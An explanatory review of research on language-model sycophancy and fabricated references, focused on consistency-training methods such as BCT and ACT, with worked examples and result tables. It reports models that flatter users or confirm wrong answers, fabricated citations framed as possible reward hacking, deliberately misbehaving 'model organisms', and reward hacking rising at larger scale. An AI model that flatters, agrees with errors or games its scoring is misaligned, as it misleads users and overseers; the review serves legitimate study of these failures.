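The research behind a November 2026 report in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* supports a narrower claim than the report's title. The report, by Vladimir Gubailovsky, is called *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but They Flatter More and More*, which implies that hallucination has fallen while sycophancy has risen.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called the finding expired if the effect had shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size. They found that 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

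The finding that models invent references was among those that had expired. In 2023, 55% of the references in GPT-3.5's literature reviews were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still did. Findings about invented software package names and errors on niche subjects had weakened but still held.

On these tests, fabricated references had declined, and the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had disappeared. The only form of flattery that increased was praise that follows the user's preference, such as warmer comments on a text that the user says they like.

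These results don't contradict those of Tang and colleagues, because a model can pass the original tests that Queen and Zou repeated and still give way to 25 turns of new arguments. An expired finding may still hold for some models, because the verdict depends on the overall trend.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) had already separated sycophantic praise from sycophantic agreement. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that repeats the 5 shows sycophantic agreement. A model that calls the user brilliant shows sycophantic praise, whether or not it gets the answer right. The protocol above measures only agreement, so a tester who wanted to include praise would need to score the tone of the replies separately.

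The two failures could still share a cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hypothesizes that training on human preferences encourages fake references, because a made-up reference looks as convincing as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it. Sharma and colleagues gave a similar explanation for sycophancy, though later studies found that much of it appears before preference training. The 2026 study tests its hypothesis by comparing checkpoints of the same models from before and after each stage of training. Some of its questions have no correct reference, so any reference the model gives is invented. Running the joint protocol on the same checkpoints would show whether invented references and sycophancy increase at the same stage.

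## Training models to be consistent

Developers can try to stop a model from changing its answers for no good reason by using *consistency training*, which rewards the model for giving similar answers to related inputs. This usually doesn't require known correct answers, because the model's own answer to one version of a question serves as the target for the other versions. That makes the training less expensive, but it can strengthen a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

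### Scoring answers in groups

Ordinary training scores each answer by itself. Pres and colleagues propose scoring answers to related inputs together. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, their consistency function is

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = 0 if the answers are related as they should be, −1 if they aren't

Training then maximises the average of φ over answers sampled from the model. The required relation can be that the answers mean the same thing, as for paraphrases and user cues, or that they change to match the prompt, as for contradictory statements.

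Suppose a model answers the plain rice question with China 80% of the time and India 20%, but a user cue changes this to 30% and 70%. An answer to the plain question and an answer to the cued one then agree in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of cases, so the average φ is −0.62. A model that always answers India gets a perfect 0, and so does one that answers every question with "I'm not sure". To rule out such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues add the ordinary training objective:

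total = ordinary objective + λ × average φ

λ sets how much consistency counts. If the ordinary objective is the share of right answers and λ is 1, the wavering model scores 0.55 − 0.62 = −0.07, the model that always says India scores 0, and the model that always says China scores 1. The consistently wrong model therefore scores higher than one that is right more than half the time. Lowering λ to 0.5 raises the wavering model's score to 0.24, above that of the consistently wrong model.

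Pres and colleagues also allow the ordinary objective to measure closeness to an earlier version of the model. That would stop the model from defaulting to "I'm not sure", but it would preserve the earlier version's errors along with its knowledge.

Another side effect of the objective is that it rewards certainty as well as resistance to the cue. If the model says China 80% of the time with and without the cue, the cue has no influence, yet two sampled answers still agree only 68% of the time. The model can improve its score by always giving its most common answer. On questions where it was only guessing, this would turn varied wrong answers into one repeated error, which resampling can't detect. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it, which may avoid this pressure.

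### Training on outputs

The best-known method dates from 2024, when Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT:

1. Ask the model a question without a cue and save its answer, including any reasoning.
2. Add a cue that names an answer option chosen at random.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the cued question.
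4. Mix in ordinary instructions with the model's own replies, so that it keeps following instructions well.

The random choice in step 2 matters because the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests if the cue always named a wrong option.

For each cued question, the training minimises

loss = −log p(saved answer | cued question)

If the saved answer is "China" and the cue has reduced its probability to 0.3, the loss is 1.20 with natural logarithms. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.22. The loss doesn't depend on whether the saved answer is true, so it would be calculated the same way if the saved answer were "India".

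Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples and tested it on other datasets. Before training, the model chose a wrong option 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. After training, the difference was 3 points. In a control model trained on its own answers to plain questions, the difference was 16 points, so about a third of the improvement may have come from further training alone.

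Some of the benefit carried over to kinds of pressure that weren't in the training data. The share of correct answers that the model changed after "Are you sure?" fell from 50% to 17%, compared with 39% for the control. But when the prompt contained a whole argument for a wrong answer, the argument's effect fell only from 67 to 59 points.

### Training on hidden states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried matching a model's hidden states instead of its answers. They first tested the idea without training, by copying the hidden states from a plain prompt into a run with a cue. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. When they copied the states at only one layer, it avoided the wrong answer 65% of the time.

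Their training method, ACT, teaches the model to produce such states itself:

1. Run the plain prompt through the original model and record the hidden states after every layer.
2. Run the cued prompt through the model in training.
3. Compare the hidden states of the tokens that both prompts end with.
4. Adjust the model to bring the new states closer to the recorded ones.

The loss is the squared distance between the two states, averaged over layers and shared tokens:

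loss = average of ‖h(cued) − h(plain)‖²

If a hidden state had only two numbers, (1.5, 1) with the cue and (1, 2) without it, the squared distance would be 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. Irpan and colleagues use only the shared ending because training on every token made the models behave erratically. The shared ending contains the whole question if the cue comes first but almost nothing if the cue comes last, in which case ACT has little to train on.

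The table shows how often each model avoided a user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoided suggestion: untrained | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
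| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. BCT still helped it a little, but ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The comparison has no control like Chua and colleagues', so some of the gains may again come from further training alone.

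The results give a good reason to use the model's own answers as targets. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 instead of its own, its accuracy fell to 66.4%.

BCT and ACT also seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT trained the model to answer plain and cued prompts alike, but moved the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt further apart.

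### Good suggestions lose influence too

These tests used only wrong suggestions. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tested correct ones. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns, taken from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026).

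All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of right suggestions about as much. On questions the models answered wrongly without a suggestion, the two reductions differed by at most 7 percentage points when the suggestion came before the answer options.

The choice of training target helps explain this. The cue named the right answer in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but Gemma's plain answer was different on 144 of those and Llama's on 114. On these questions, BCT trained the model to reject the correct suggestion and keep its own wrong answer.

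The effect of training also depended heavily on the cue's position. The training prompts always placed the cue before the question. Among cues that were about equally effective before training, ACT reduced Llama's tendency to follow wrong cues by 82% when they came before the answer options, but by only 17% when they came after. BCT made Llama follow wrong cues at the very end of the prompt more often than it had before training.

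Gupta, Zhang and Jin also took a few attention heads known to carry cues to the answer and reset them to the values they had without a cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Training had evidently weakened the cues' effect without removing the path through which they affected the answer.

A trivial solution can look like success. After rate matching, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions when given no cue. A model that favours D will seem to resist any suggestion of A, B or C, whether or not it has learned to handle suggestions better.

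### When training entrenches sycophancy

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied the effects of consistency training on models that already behave badly. They applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 "model organisms", models fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four controlled ways. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on about 20 greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too, in 77.6% of cases on average.

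Five of the seven methods generate new training answers, or labels, from the model's own output. BCT and ACT instead train the model to behave the same way on plain and cued prompts. Only 43 of the 174 sycophancy runs (25%) reduced sycophancy. The last row of the table is a control with no selection or revision of answers.

| Method | What the model learns from | Average change in sycophancy (points) | Runs that reduced it |
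|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers | +4.2 | 4 of 27 |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three differently generated answers, chosen by another model | −1.7 | 11 of 26 |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that agree across formats | +4.2 | 6 of 27 |
| Self-refinement | Its own revised drafts | +7.8 | 6 of 27 |
| Self-rewarding | Answers with its own scores attached | +6.0 | 7 of 27 |
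| BCT | Its outputs on plain prompts | +10.0 | 7 of 20 |
| ACT | Its hidden states on plain prompts | +18.8 | 2 of 20 |
| Plain self-training | Its single greedy answer | −0.7 | 6 of 20 |

The run counts for the label-generation methods include models with 70 billion parameters, but the averages cover only smaller models. BCT's results varied too much to show a reliable tendency in either direction.

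These results seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, probably because the two studies started from different models. BCT and ACT train a model to behave on altered prompts as it does on the plain prompt, so they spread its existing behaviour, good or bad. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered plain prompts without sycophancy, whereas Africa and Mani say that their models' answers to plain prompts often already showed the bad behaviour.

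The rice question is an example of the good outcome. The model says China 80% of the time when asked plainly and 30% of the time when the user states a wrong opinion. BCT trains it towards 80% in both cases, so the user's opinion loses its influence.

Consistency training can make a model less accurate if the model has learned to approve any proposed answer. Suppose the plain prompt is "A student says the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. Is that right?" The right answer is 6, but the model says yes 90% of the time. When the user claims the answer as their own, the model says yes only 70% of the time. Training the model to respond to this cued version as it does to the plain prompt raises the 70% to about 90%. The model is then more consistent, but it corrects the user in only about 10% of cases instead of 30%.

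This explanation doesn't fully account for the results with BCT and ACT. In Africa and Mani's example of a training pair, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious how a sycophantic answer could arise. The training may also have damaged the models. Across all four kinds of misbehaviour, the ACT and BCT runs averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the label-generation runs averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its abilities could agree with a wrong answer because it can no longer work out the right one.

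The effect of label generation also varied greatly between models. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base model Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that the later training protects against the effect, but they compared only one such pair of models. The average increase across all five smaller models was about 4 points. If each model counts equally, base Llama accounts for nearly all of that increase, and the other three models rose by less than half a point on average.

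The control suggests that training on the model's own answers doesn't by itself amplify sycophancy. This makes sense, because a model trained on its own most likely answers to similar prompts has little to change. Africa and Mani attribute the increase under the other methods to selecting or revising the answers, but the evidence for this is still thin. Only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control in a direct comparison, and most of the other methods sampled their answers while the control used greedy decoding. The answers with higher selection scores also weren't clearly more sycophantic than the rest.

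### Training for stable answers to paraphrases

Yu and colleagues, who use a paraphrasing model to find wordings that cause errors, also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on that model's paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions. They then tested Qwen3-8B with up to eight new paraphrases per question. The table gives results for paraphrases by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. The last three rows are calculated from the shares of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly under every wording and under at least one wording.

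| | SimpleQuestions, before → after | PopQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over paraphrases | 21.6% → 26.3% | 15.9% → 17.9% |
| Right under every wording | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Right under some wordings only | 36.3% → 17.6% | 20.4% → 13.9% |
| Right under no wording | 58.0% → 64.0% | 73.5% → 75.5% |

The training reduced inconsistency much more than it reduced errors. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions with mixed results fell by half, but nearly three quarters of the answers were still wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more consistent on questions it could already answer, rather than learning new facts. They call the experiment preliminary. It compares the trained model only with the original, so it doesn't show whether training on these difficult paraphrases works better than training on ordinary ones.

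The last row shows that the share of SimpleQuestions items the model never answered correctly rose by 6 percentage points after training. If the model now gives the same wrong answer to every wording of these questions, a paraphrase test will miss some hallucinations that it used to flag. The published figures don't show whether the wrong answers matched one another.

### What to check before and after training

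Before training, the developer should check the answers that will become targets, using a sample of questions with known answers to measure how often the model is wrong or sycophantic even on plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered out prompts on which the model already behaved badly. Filtering factual questions this way requires correct answers, which removes part of the method's advantage. If sycophancy is common in the answers to plain prompts, Africa and Mani recommend reducing it by other means first.

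The developer should also keep the original model and train a control on its own plain answers, with the same amount of data. Testing the original, the control and the trained model on the same new questions then allows several checks:

- Suggest right answers as well as wrong ones, and put the suggestions in several places in the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and Jin count training as selective if the influence of wrong suggestions falls by at least 5 percentage points and that of right ones by no more than half as much.
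- Measure accuracy without any suggestion, and count refusals and the use of each answer letter. A model that says "I'm not sure" or "D" more often may only look more resistant.
- For paraphrases, report how many questions the model gets right under every wording, under some and under none. Where it is always wrong, check whether it repeats the same answer.
- If a consistency score will flag doubtful answers in use, measure its AUROC again and choose a new cut-off. Training may have removed the disagreement that the old one relied on.
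- Test the exact version that users will get, and read the full answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that the first output token disagreed with the written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. Merging the small set of weights added in training into the main model, at reduced numerical precision, also changed the results of 48 out of 51 checkpoints by more than they had decided to tolerate.

A method that works on a small model can fail on a larger one. In Africa and Mani's tests, label-generation methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) in 58% of runs on smaller models. None of the ten runs at 70 billion parameters reduced it, and the rate of reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points.
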